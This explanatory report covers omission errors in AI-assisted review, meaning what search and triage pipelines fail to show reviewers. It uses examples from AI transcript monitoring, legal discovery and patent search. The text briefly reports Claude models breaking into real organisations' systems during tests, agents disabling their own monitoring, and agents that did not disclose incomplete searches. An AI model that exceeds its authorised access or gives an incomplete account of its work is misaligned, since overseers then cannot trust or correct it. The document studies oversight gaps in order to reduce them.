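# Errors of omission in AI-assisted oversight: how to detect and bound what an assistant never shows its reviewers

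## What an omission error is and how it is measured

In AI-assisted oversight, a person checks a body of material, or another AI's work, and an AI assistant selects what that person sees. People use it when there is more material than they can read. For example, a company might have 10,000 transcripts of AI agents at work, each a log of one agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and a safety reviewer who has time to read 300. An assistant goes through all 10,000 and passes on the 300 that look most like misconduct. The reviewer reads them and finds that nearly all deserved a human's attention. But the reviewer has learned nothing about the other 9,700, which could contain no further misconduct or several hundred cases of it without changing which 300 the assistant passed on.

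An omission error is a relevant item or fact that exists but is missing from what the reviewer sees. A commission error is a wrong or invented item that the reviewer does see, such as a harmless transcript that the assistant flagged as misconduct, or a citation in a legal brief to a case that no court decided. Something is relevant if the review is meant to find it, such as misconduct, documents that answer a legal request, or studies that meet a set of criteria.

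A reviewer can usually check for a commission error in a few minutes by opening the transcript or looking up the citation, but an omission leaves nothing to look up. Williams (2026) draws this distinction in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules that New York's courts and bar associations have issued on AI-assisted legal work: "Nothing in the output points to what is absent." Under the court system's model rule, users of AI are to make sure that a filing contains no fabricated cases or statutes, which is a check for commission errors. A brief that overlooks a higher court's controlling decision would pass it. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot catch such a gap even in principle, and that a lawyer would have to redo the research to find it.

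A commission error takes time to read, but the reviewer can then discard the item. An omission also affects every later stage, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, because nobody can review, label or learn from an item that never arrived. If the company trains its next assistant on the reviewer's 300 verdicts, the training data will include corrections for the harmless transcripts the current assistant flagged but none for the misconduct it missed.

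### The two-by-two table

The corpus is the full, listed collection of items that someone could search, here the 10,000 transcripts. The candidate set is the 300 that the assistant selects for human review, and the excluded pool is the remaining 9,700. Suppose an auditor with unlimited time read the whole corpus and found 712 relevant transcripts, 285 of them in the candidate set. Four counts then describe the outcome: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN).

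| | Candidate set | Excluded pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 285 (TP) | 427 (FN) | 712 |
| Not relevant | 15 (FP) | 9,273 (TN) | 9,288 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 (N) |

The 15 are commission errors and the 427 are omission errors. All the standard measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the candidate set that is relevant | TP / (TP + FP) | 285 / 300 = 95% |
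| Recall | share of all relevant items that reach the candidate set | TP / (TP + FN) | 285 / 712 = 40% |
| Prevalence | share of the whole corpus that is relevant | (TP + FN) / N | 712 / 10,000 = 7.1% |
| Elusion | share of the excluded pool that is relevant | FN / (FN + TN) | 427 / 9,700 = 4.4% |
| Missed mass | missed relevant items as a share of the whole corpus | FN / N | 427 / 10,000 = 4.3% |

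Lawyers often call prevalence "richness." Elusion is the least familiar of the five measures. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes it as precision in the unreviewed documents, except that lower is better.

Precision is the only measure in the second table that the reviewer can calculate from the 300 transcripts alone, because every other formula contains FN. Precision uses only the left-hand column of counts and recall only the top row, so they share a single cell and one hardly constrains the other. If the left-hand column is fixed, precision stays at 95% whatever the value of FN, while recall can range from 100%, if none of the 9,700 excluded transcripts is relevant, down to 2.9% (285 / 9,985), if all of them are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn this observation into a proof that labels from the candidate set cannot usefully bound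 the missed mass.

Low recall means that the reviewer is missing relevant transcripts, but the cause may be limited room rather than poor selection by the assistant. With 712 relevant transcripts and room for 300, even a perfect selection reaches only 42%.

### Why low elusion can hide poor recall

In the table, an elusion of 4.4% goes with the loss of 60% of the relevant items. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn litigators against treating an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%. In their example, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. A review selects 100,000 documents, but only 55,000 of them are relevant, so 45,000 relevant documents remain among the 900,000 discarded. Elusion is only 5% because it divides the 45,000 missed documents by all 900,000 discarded ones. The miss rate (one minus recall) divides them by the 100,000 relevant documents,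 which gives a miss rate of 45% and a recall of 55%.

The gap widens as relevant items become rarer. If the corpus of 10,000 transcripts contained only 50 cases of misconduct, and the assistant's candidate set of 300 included 20 of them, recall would again be 40%. But the 30 missed cases would be among 9,700 discarded transcripts, so elusion would drop to 0.3%. A manager who hears that 99.7% of the discarded transcripts were harmless will probably feel reassured, although the reviewer never saw most of the misconduct.

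Two ways of writing the missed mass connect the measures:

missed mass = (excluded pool / corpus) × elusion = prevalence × (1 − recall)

and therefore

recall = 1 − missed mass / prevalence.

For the first table this gives 1 − 0.0427 / 0.0712, or 40%, as it should. The second equation also shows that the recall guaranteed by a bound on the missed mass depends on prevalence. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari take a corpus with a prevalence of 1% and an audit that certifies a missed mass of at most 0.5%, which guarantees a recall of only 50%. At a prevalence of 35%, the same bound would guarantee 98.6%. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that prevalence in systematic-review collections ranges from below 1% to 35%.

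The measure a review should target depends on its purpose. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest that litigants may care about the absolute amount of relevant material left behind, while systematic reviewers usually state their requirement as recall. Measuring the absolute amount requires labels only from the excluded pool, while recall also requires a count of the relevant items in the candidate set. Neither measure accounts for severity, so missing a transcript of an agent disabling its monitoring counts the same as missing one of an agent padding a report.

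### Recall of one stage and recall of the whole process

Most reviews select documents in several steps. A legal team may run keyword searches first and then apply technology-assisted review, in which a learning system ranks or selects the remaining documents for people to read. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that recall must be measured against all the relevant documents in the entire collection, whatever tools were used to retrieve them, and criticises vendors who would validate only the learning system and not the keyword step. In an example from ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, keywords keep 50% of the relevant documents and the learning system finds 70% of those, which multiplies to an overall recall of 35%. Reporting only the 70% would be accurate for the second step but would mislead anyone who took it as the recall of the whole process.

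Human reviewers also miss items. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a comparison in which Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave LLP measured this in June 2026. A team of 24 reviewed a set of 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, with a learning system choosing what they read next. The customary check, a sample of the documents the system had set aside, found nothing relevant, and the software reported a recall of 100%. A subject-matter expert, working blind, then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the entire set and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found 64% of those 73. Because the sample contained so few relevant documents, that estimate is uncertain by about eleven percentage points either way, but it is still far below 100%.

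Both numbers were accurate for what they measured. The system had passed the missing documents to the human reviewers, who read them and marked them as not relevant, so a sample of the system's discards could not contain them. The reviewers misjudged documents they had seen, but to a supervising lawyer or an opposing party, who sees only what the team hands over, these errors are omissions. Anyone quoting a recall figure therefore has to say whose view it describes.

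The same study shows a weakness in all of these measures, which is that they depend on somebody's judgement of relevance. When the researchers showed the expert an AI system's reasoning about documents he had marked as not relevant, he changed his mind on ten of them, which raised the figure in the top row of the table from 73 to 83. Cameron notes that nobody ran the test in the other direction, and that no second expert was there to judge whether the AI had corrected the first one or merely persuaded him.

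### Where omissions arise

In US civil litigation, a party must often hand over all the documents that answer a request. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts how the coordinators of the Legal Track, a series of shared tests for legal search systems, distinguished this work from web search, where users are usually content with a few good results. When a request is for "all" the evidence, recall matters most. Systematic reviews, which gather every study on a scientific question, also need high recall because one missing trial can change the pooled result.

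Patent examination is a little different because a single document can be enough to defeat a claim. An examiner compares an application with the prior art, the earlier patents and publications against which the law judges it. An examiner who has 90% of the related documents but lacks the one that defeats the claim has missed the document that matters most. In compliance audits, an auditor who looks only at the transactions that a screening tool flagged is in the same position as the transcript reviewer.

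An AI-written summary can omit a fact because the retrieval step did not fetch the relevant passage, or because the model received the passage and left the fact out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari separate the two because their audit methods address only retrieval failures. A reader of the summary cannot see that a fact is missing or tell which failure caused the omission.

AI companies already routinely triage AI transcripts. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

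### Closed and open corpora

A closed corpus is one that somebody can list in full, such as the emails on a company's server, the records that a database search returned, or the transcripts in a log store. An auditor with the list knows the size of the excluded pool without reading it and can draw items from it at random, which makes elusion and missed mass measurable. An open corpus, such as the web, has no such list. A searcher can still check the precision of the results, but N and TN are unknown and nobody can draw a random sample of what the search left out, so recall has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

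In many tasks, only part of what could be omitted can be listed. A patent office can list what is in its own database, but prior art also includes publications that no database holds. Williams contrasts document review, which has a closed population and a known denominator, with a brief drafted by an AI system, which is a single piece of writing and not a sample of anything. That seems right for a brief, whose possible sources are all of the law. It is less clear for a summary of 10,000 stored transcripts, because the transcripts can be listed, though someone must still decide what counts as a fact worth including.

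A list can also be incomplete without looking so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and these looked like the complete set. In September Anthropic reported that it had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look, and that the search had missed some transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident in them, which no random sample of the 141,006 runs could have revealed.

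The first review's recall was three in four by incident and six in seven by transcript. Both figures are upper limits, because the totals include missed cases only if later searches found them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The first stage screened out some 472 million transcripts, so how reassuring this result is depends on that stage's recall.

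## How an assistant's queries and cut-offs limit what is found

Anthropic's scan applied a single filter to the transcripts before a model read them. Most AI search pipelines have several filters in a row, and a relevant item reaches the reviewer only if it passes all of them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a safety reviewer asks an assistant for every record of an AI agent interfering with its own monitoring, and the company holds 1,000 such records. The assistant searches the main transcript store but never opens a contractor's archive and a ticketing system, which together hold 200 of the records.

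The assistant then writes queries, such as "disable monitoring" and "turn off logging", and sends them to a search index. A keyword index finds passages that contain the query's words. An embedding index turns every passage and query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. In one transcript, an agent edits a configuration file so that alerts go to an unused address. A keyword index would miss this passage because it contains none of the words in either query, and an embedding index might place it closer to routine maintenance than to sabotage.

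The index ranks the matching records, and the assistant keeps only the top ones, say the first 2,000. A language model then reads each of these, or an excerpt from it, and rejects those it judges irrelevant. Finally, the assistant writes a summary, which can leave out facts from records that passed every earlier step.

The table follows the 1,000 records as far as the summary, with invented survival rates.

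| Step | Share kept | Records left | Trace of a lost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | 80% | 800 | None, unless someone knows that the source exists |
| Query wording and index match | 85% | 680 | The text of the queries, but nothing about the record |
| Ranking cut-off | 95% | 646 | A rank below the cut-off, if the system saves it |
| Model screening | 90% | 581 | The model's rejection, if the system saves it |

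Overall recall is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 58%.

The summary leaves out 419 of the 1,000 records, although no single rate looks alarming. A test of only the last two steps would show a recall of 86% (0.95 × 0.90) because it would not count the 320 records lost earlier. The same omission occurs in ACEDS's example of keyword searches followed by a learning system. Even a flawless screening model would raise overall recall only to 65%.

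The early losses are also the hardest to trace, because a source that the assistant never opened leaves no entry in any log. An expert reading the query log might notice that an obvious synonym is missing. Later losses are easier to trace, since an auditor can reread a sample of the rejected records to check the screening and read further down the ranking to check the cut-off.

*A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (Achkar, Gollub and Potthast, 2026) assembles 1,212 reviews and tests how many of each review's references a search can find from the review's title and objective. With a cut-off of 100 results, an embedding search found 37% of the references. Half of the reviews had 74 references or fewer, so for most of them a perfect ranking would have fitted nearly all the references into those 100 results. Raising the cut-off to 1,000 recovered many of the missed references,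 bringing the share found to 70%, but only about 6% of the 1,000 results were relevant.

Screening can keep nearly all relevant records if its designers accept a long list. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, small models with prompts that favoured inclusion caught every relevant record in the reviews studied, though they also let through many irrelevant ones. Lenient screening cannot recover a record that the query did not match.

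### The vocabulary problem

Queries fail partly because people use different words for the same thing. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and Gomez recorded the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. Their simulations showed that if a system accepts only its designer's favourite word for each object, users will fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Accepting every name that people use for an object improved success several-fold.

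That remedy works when somebody has already catalogued the objects and can attach more names to them. Someone searching for unknown documents has the harder job of guessing which words those documents use.

Experts' searches also differ. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* compared searches that librarians built for the same reviews with the same text-mining tool. For one review, one librarian's search found 84% of the relevant records, another's found 39%, and a conventional search found 58%. A reader who saw only one of the three result lists could not have told what share of the relevant records it contained.

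### Blair and Maron's lawyers

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the best-known measurement of how this affects a real search. A company defending a large lawsuit had loaded just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, into STAIRS, IBM's full-text search system. Its two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the system turned the requests into queries, and the lawyers read the results and asked for further searches as often as they liked. The lawyers required at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

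The researchers then looked for what the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have needed to be impractically large. Instead, the researchers sampled parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

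Across 40 requests, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. (The researchers used the other 11 requests to check their methods.) Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% average is a maximum, because the count left out relevant documents in the parts that nobody sampled.

Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers thought they had found 75% of the relevant documents because they had mistaken precision for recall. To test this, they checked the requests where a lawyer accepted the first set of results. Precision was higher there, at 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their other explanation was that the lawyers could recognise an important document with almost perfect consistency when they saw it, but could not remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing.

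The paralegals were not at fault either. When the lawyers searched on five of the requests themselves, their average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, and this difference was again too small to be significant.

The wording of the missed documents varied widely. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but people involved in it, who were perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty." The minutes of one meeting never named the subject because everyone present knew why they were there. For one request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that retrieved further relevant documents. Another search began with "trap correction," which other documents called the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system." The system's inventor called it the "Roman circle method," and files about tests in another city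 called it the "air truck." The researchers spent more than 40 hours on this one search and stopped because they ran out of time.

A language model would readily suggest "incident" and "event" as substitutes for "accident," and could add common misspellings, which also caused searches in the study to miss documents. But nobody could guess "air truck" from "trap correction" just by knowing English well. The researchers found the term by reading documents and following the names in them. An AI assistant that writes all its queries before reading anything will miss such documents for the same reason the paralegals did.

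Blair and Maron also explained why recall falls as a collection grows. Many single words in their database matched more than 10,000 documents, so searchers narrowed their queries by requiring more words. Each added word lowers the chance of retrieving a relevant document, because the searcher must think of the word and the document must contain it. Suppose a searcher has a 0.6 chance of using one word and a 0.5 chance of using another, and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing the first and a 0.6 chance of containing the second. A query requiring both words then retrieves the document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five required words and every probability at 0.7, the chance falls below 3%.

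The calculation treats the words as independent, which they rarely are, and covers only one query, though the paralegals ran many. It still helps explain why full-text search looked so much better in earlier tests, which used collections of a few hundred documents.

### Boolean queries written by language models

A Boolean query joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. Systematic reviewers rely on these queries because other researchers can rerun them exactly, and specialist librarians can spend weeks writing one. But a survey in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that published reviews and protocols rarely report testing how much their search strings miss.

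*Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* (2023) was the first large study of whether a language model could write these queries. It compared ChatGPT's queries with the original expert queries on two collections of medical reviews, CLEF TAR (72 topics) and Seed (40 topics). On CLEF TAR, the prompt that gave ChatGPT its highest recall included a good example query. The resulting queries found 50% of the relevant studies, while the experts' queries found 83%. Precision was low for both but higher for ChatGPT, at 7.5% against 2.1%. When the researchers ran the same prompt ten times, recall varied more than precision. Two people could therefore enter the same prompt and find different shares of the relevant studies, with little in the results to show them the difference.

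A year later, Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation*, tried to repeat the experiment with several models and up to ten random seeds per prompt. Their best recall on CLEF TAR was only 15%. Small changes in the set-up could make a large difference. For a review of thyroid cancer in autopsy studies, the expert query found about three-quarters of the relevant studies. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote a query that found 35% of them when it answered in plain text. When it had to return the query in the structured format JSON, the query retrieved three records, none of them relevant.

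Wang, Scells and colleagues, who ran the 2023 study, replied with their own replication, *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025). They attributed the low scores mainly to Staudinger and colleagues keeping malformed queries, many of which retrieved nothing. The original study had discarded such queries and generated new ones. Staudinger and colleagues had themselves counted misplaced brackets in 1,771 of 11,200 queries. Wang and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, but their explanation fits the results. With an automatic check for valid queries, GPT-3.5 reached 51% on CLEF TAR with the same kind of prompt, almost exactly the original figure.

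Wang and colleagues tested ten models. The best was o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, which came within 20 percentage points of the experts on both collections. Newer models were not always safer choices. GPT-4 never passed 32% on CLEF TAR and did worse than the older GPT-3.5.

The next table gives the average recall of each study's best prompt, leaving out prompts that start from a study already known to be relevant.

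| Study | Collection | Model | Model's recall | Experts' recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* | CLEF TAR | ChatGPT | 50% | 83% |
| Staudinger and colleagues | CLEF TAR | GPT-3.5 | 15% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | CLEF TAR | o1 | 65% | 84% |
| *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* | Seed | ChatGPT | 13% | 74% |
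| Staudinger and colleagues | Seed | GPT-3.5 | 27% | 71% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seed | o1 | 58% | 72% |
| Achkar and colleagues | Computer science reviews | GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 34% |

The experts' 34% in the last row understates their skill. Achkar and colleagues had to remove database-specific features from the expert queries, and they counted a review's reference list as the set to find, although reference lists usually include background reading that no search was meant to retrieve. The second problem also affects the model's 10%, which is still less than a third of the experts' figure on the same test.

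Work from 2026 suggests that training or more careful prompting improves AI-written queries. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results, to train models to write Boolean queries. The trained model approached the effectiveness of expert queries while retrieving 10 to 16 times fewer documents. Nasser (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, split the task into a sequence of smaller prompts and reported an average recall of 90% on part of another dataset. Because the two results come from different collections, they do not show which method is better. Tay (2026), in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, a blog post on library search, acknowledges the progress but judges AI-written queries too unreliable to replace expert searchers.

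Most of the models in these experiments are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so their exact scores are probably out of date. The finding that models lose recall when asked to improve an existing query is more durable. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's refinements of the experts' CLEF TAR queries raised precision from 2% to 8% but lowered recall from 83% to 51%. In the 2025 replication, all nine models that attempted this lost recall, and the best of them kept 71%. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a search string will probably be pleased with the shorter, cleaner list of results, despite the lost recall.

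### The recall of search agents

Newer assistants work as agents, which search, read some of what they find, write code and search again. A benchmark can measure their recall only on tasks for which somebody already knows the complete set of answers.

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026) contains 900 such questions about the open web. One requires a list of every country that met certain conditions on population, life expectancy and measles immunisation in 2023. The best system tested, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave exactly the right set of answers to 66% of the questions, and all the right answers plus some wrong ones to another 10%. It therefore left out at least one correct answer on about 24% of the questions, including those it got entirely wrong.

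Some of the failures came from stopping too soon. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and gave up. Readers of that answer could at least see that something was missing. More often, agents found most of a list but missed its obscure entries.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, ran a more demanding test in November 2026 with newer models. They built ten tasks from closed collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. Every document already had a label, so they could measure recall exactly. One task was to find all the medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. About 5% of the documents in each collection were relevant. Each agent made 100 runs on random halves of the collections. For comparison, the researchers also had a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, read every document.

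| System | Recall | Precision | Text processed, as a multiple of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol, in Codex | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra, in Codex | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 |

The models run commands and open files through the programs Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, the GPT models looked at a small sample of documents, wrote filtering rules based on it, and applied them to the rest. In nearly all its runs, Opus divided the collection into batches and gave each batch to a smaller model to read.

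The agents had little trouble judging documents they were given. With just 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three scored 93% or 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Most of the loss came from documents that the model never read. On the largest collection, where the task was to find statements that contradict an accompanying passage, GPT-6.1-Sol saw no text from 99% of the documents, and its recall was 18%. Opus had the whole collection read in 179 batches, and its recall was 80%.

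Rules also failed in ways that more searching would not fix. When asked to find faulty programs, GPT-6.1-Sol ran each program on the sample inputs provided. Of the 305 faulty programs, 221 passed these sample tests and failed only on hidden tests, and GPT-6.1-Sol missed 197 of those 221.

When the two GPT agents searched each whole collection instead of a tenth of it, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for one and from 84% to 53% for the other, while precision hardly changed. A reviewer who spot-checked the returned documents would have seen the same quality and had no sign that the agents were missing more. Blair and Maron had predicted this kind of decline four decades earlier, but in their account the searcher narrowed queries to keep the output manageable, while these agents wrote rules to avoid reading the documents.

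Opus lost relevant documents later in the pipeline. On the drug-reaction task, it filtered the papers by keyword and had a smaller model rate excerpts from those that remained. Of 232 relevant papers it missed in the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, 196 passed the keyword filter but received ratings below a cut-off that Opus had chosen. Saving the ratings from that run would have let an auditor find most of the missing papers.

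The agents' final messages did not reliably warn that a search was incomplete. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents never acknowledged that their search had been incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus said its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned some limitation. Opus warned of gaps much more often, although it had fewer of them.

For a closed collection, having a cheap model read every document may be a practical alternative (last row of the table). This requires no search queries or ranking cut-offs, and in this test it matched Opus's recall for about a tenth of the cost. The model still missed about one in five relevant documents because it misjudged them when it read them, and more than half of what it returned was irrelevant.

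Benchmark figures for recall also depend on when a document counts as found. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the agent returned in its answer. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) counts every relevant document the agent has seen, so an agent could score well on recall and still leave most of them out of its report.

### Why many queries can miss the same items

One remedy is to run more queries and merge the results. If the reviewer receives everything that any query returned, merging cannot lower recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that adding another detector to a union cannot increase the missed mass, though it gives the reviewer more to check. How much recall improves depends on whether the queries miss different items.

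Suppose one query finds 56% of the relevant items. If five such queries missed items independently, together they would miss less than 2% (0.44 to the fifth power). But suppose 30% of the relevant items use a name that the model never includes in a query, and each query independently finds 80% of the rest. One query still finds 56% (0.70 × 0.80), but two find 67%, three find 69%, and no number of queries can find more than 70%. Because the fourth and fifth queries return almost nothing new, the searcher may conclude that the search is complete. Methods that estimate the total number of relevant items from the overlap between searches can underestimate it for the same reason.

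Queries from one model are likely to share such gaps because they come from the same training and the same reading of the request. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, but Wang and colleagues describe one case. For a review of rabies vaccination, GPT-4, Mistral and Zephyr all wrote queries that required each document to mention "systematic review" or "meta-analysis." The prompt had asked for a query for a systematic review, and the models seem to have treated that purpose as a requirement for the search results. A reviewer needs the original studies, most of which contain neither phrase. GPT-4 and Mistral were developed by different companies, so even switching models would not have reliably avoided the error.

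Variation helps more when it comes from the documents. Wang and colleagues also had models build a query from the vocabulary of a study already known to be relevant, repeated this for each known study, and joined the queries with OR. On the Seed collection, GPT-3.5's recall was at most 30% when it was given only the review's title, or the title and an unrelated example. Recall rose to 64% with the best single known study, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight, and to 74% with all the queries joined, slightly above the experts' 72%.

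But precision fell to 0.02%, or about one relevant document in every 5,000, compared with about one in 29 for the experts' queries. A team may accept that if it can screen the merged list with an inexpensive model, but a team that relies on people to read the list cannot, and will impose a cut-off. Many merging methods rank a document higher when several queries return it, so the cut-off tends to remove the documents that only one query found, which are the ones the extra queries were meant to add.

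Running an agent repeatedly also introduces variation. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the Gemini agent answered 67% of questions exactly right with one run and 86% with eight. If the 86% includes every question for which any of the eight answers was right, it overstates the benefit to users, who would still have to work out which answer to trust.

Better queries also affect only one step in the pipeline. In the example of the 1,000 monitoring records, perfect wording and matching would raise overall recall from 58% to 68%. The 200 records in the contractor's archive and the ticketing system would still be missing, no matter how many queries the assistant ran on the main store.

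## What patent searches miss

Patent applicants have a stake in what a search finds, unlike the people who wrote the documents in most of the tests described so far. An application contains claims, numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own, and the examiner looks for prior art that already discloses the claimed invention or makes it obvious. Because applicants choose their own wording, they can describe a familiar device in unfamiliar terms, and a search that starts from those terms may miss an earlier patent on the same device. People use different words for the same thing even when they are trying to be helpful, but an applicant can benefit from doing so.

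*Why Weak Patents?* (Lei and Wright, 2009) explains that examiners at the US patent office must give reasons and cite supporting prior art when they reject an application, but often give no reasons when they allow one. One former examiner told Lei and Wright how sad it felt to suspect that an application was bad and find nothing to reject it with. Examiners at the time had about 16 or 17 hours for each application. A single missed document could therefore turn a rejection into a patent, and that patent would look the same as one granted after a perfect search.

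Patents are unusually good for studying omissions because professionals at several offices search for earlier patents related to the same invention. Hardly any other kind of document review is routinely repeated this way. A company that wants protection in Europe, Japan and the United States applies in all three places, and each office publishes the earlier patents it cites. Citations from the later searches show some of what the first one missed.

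### A decisive patent in different words

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, tested what happens when the decisive document does not resemble the application. They asked 221 business students to find prior art against the same patent application, which one earlier patent defeated. They randomly assigned each student to a machine-learning search tool or Boolean search and, separately, to receive keywords from an expert or not. With these four groups, they could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the expertise.

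The two groups with the machine-learning tool cited 122 and 107 different patents, while the two Boolean groups cited 204 and 158. The tool had led its users towards a smaller set of documents. Because they had all used the same ranking, their agreement did not independently confirm one another's work, though a supervisor could easily have thought it did.

The patents that students cited had a text similarity of about 0.25 to the application, where identical texts score 1. The decisive patent scored about 0.09, so a tool that ranks by similarity will list every patent scoring above 0.09 ahead of it. Suppose a collection holds ten million patents and only one in a thousand scores higher than the decisive one. The decisive patent would then be about 10,000th on the list, and a searcher who read 500 results instead of 50 would still not reach it.

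Choudhury and colleagues conclude that machine learning biased the search towards patents worded like the application's claims, and that finding the most relevant prior art took domain expertise. The expert's keywords gave students some of the expertise they lacked. This makes sense if the expert knew other names the field uses for the invention, because searching with one of them can bring a decisive patent that was deep in the original list near the top of a new one. Spending more time on the original list would not have the same effect. The researchers also found that skills specific to a generation of technology mattered, so some of what a searcher learns on one tool may be of little use on the next.

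The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it used a single application and a deliberately dissimilar target. If the target had shared the application's vocabulary, the machine-learning tool might well have performed best. The participants were also business students, who are novices at patent searching, and a professional examiner would probably have thought of some of the expert's keywords unaided. The number of different patents cited doesn't measure success either, since a group can cite 204 patents and still miss the target.

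The tool also predates language models, which is perhaps the most important limitation for anyone using the experiment today. A modern embedding index might have ranked the decisive patent much higher.

### Do newer search methods close the gap?

*DAPFAM* (2025) is a test collection for a closely related question: how well search methods find prior art from a different technical field. It contains 1,247 inventions to find prior art for and 45,336 to search through. Each entry is a patent family, the group of patent documents published in different countries for one invention, so a method gets no extra credit for finding the same invention in German and in English. An earlier family counts as relevant to an invention if a citation links the two. *DAPFAM* uses the International Patent Classification, which sorts patents by technology, to separate relevant families in the invention's own field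 from those outside it.

Some of the 249 experiments used BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, and others used embeddings from transformer models, the type of neural network behind current language models. The experiments also varied which parts of a patent served as the query and whether the index held whole documents or shorter passages. Searching by passage consistently beat searching by document, and embeddings did modestly better than BM25. But across all configurations, performance was roughly five times lower for prior art from another field than for prior art from the same field, and no method closed the gap.

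One of the methods was reciprocal rank fusion, a common way to merge the lists from several searches. It gives a document a score of 1 / (k + rank) for each list the document appears in, then adds up the scores. With the usual k of 60, a mediocre rank in two searches can count as much as an excellent rank in one. A patent that both searches rank 70th scores 2/130, which equals the 1/65 scored by a patent that one search ranks 5th and the other does not return.

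Patents from different technical fields often use different wording, because engineers in different industries have different names for the same mechanism. There are exceptions, since some patents from other fields use familiar words and some from the same field do not. But the two obstacles overlap often, and the *DAPFAM* result therefore makes it less likely that the students' difficulty was only a defect of an old tool.

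The relevance labels come from citations, so they miss any relevant patent that no examiner or applicant found. If people, like the search methods, are worse at finding prior art from other fields, the missing labels will be concentrated among cross-field patents. The test would then leave out the cross-field patents that are harder to find, so the true gap could be wider than fivefold.

*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), an evaluation of 22 embedding models, uses the same collection as an outside check on its own results. It separates the about 1,217 searches that have relevant patents in their own field from the smaller number that have relevant patents outside it. It also compares each query with every document in the collection, whereas commercial systems usually take shortcuts to save time. So if a model misses a patent, the cause must be how the model represents the text.

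Measuring same-field and cross-field searches separately matters to anyone who buys or approves a search tool, because overall recall can hide poor cross-field results. Suppose a tool finds 50% of the relevant patents in the same field and 10% of those in other fields, and that 85% of all relevant patents are in the same field. Its overall recall is 44% (0.85 × 50% + 0.15 × 10%). If the vendor doubled the cross-field figure, overall recall would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, and it would fall by the same amount if the tool found no cross-field patents at all.

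### What the first official search finds

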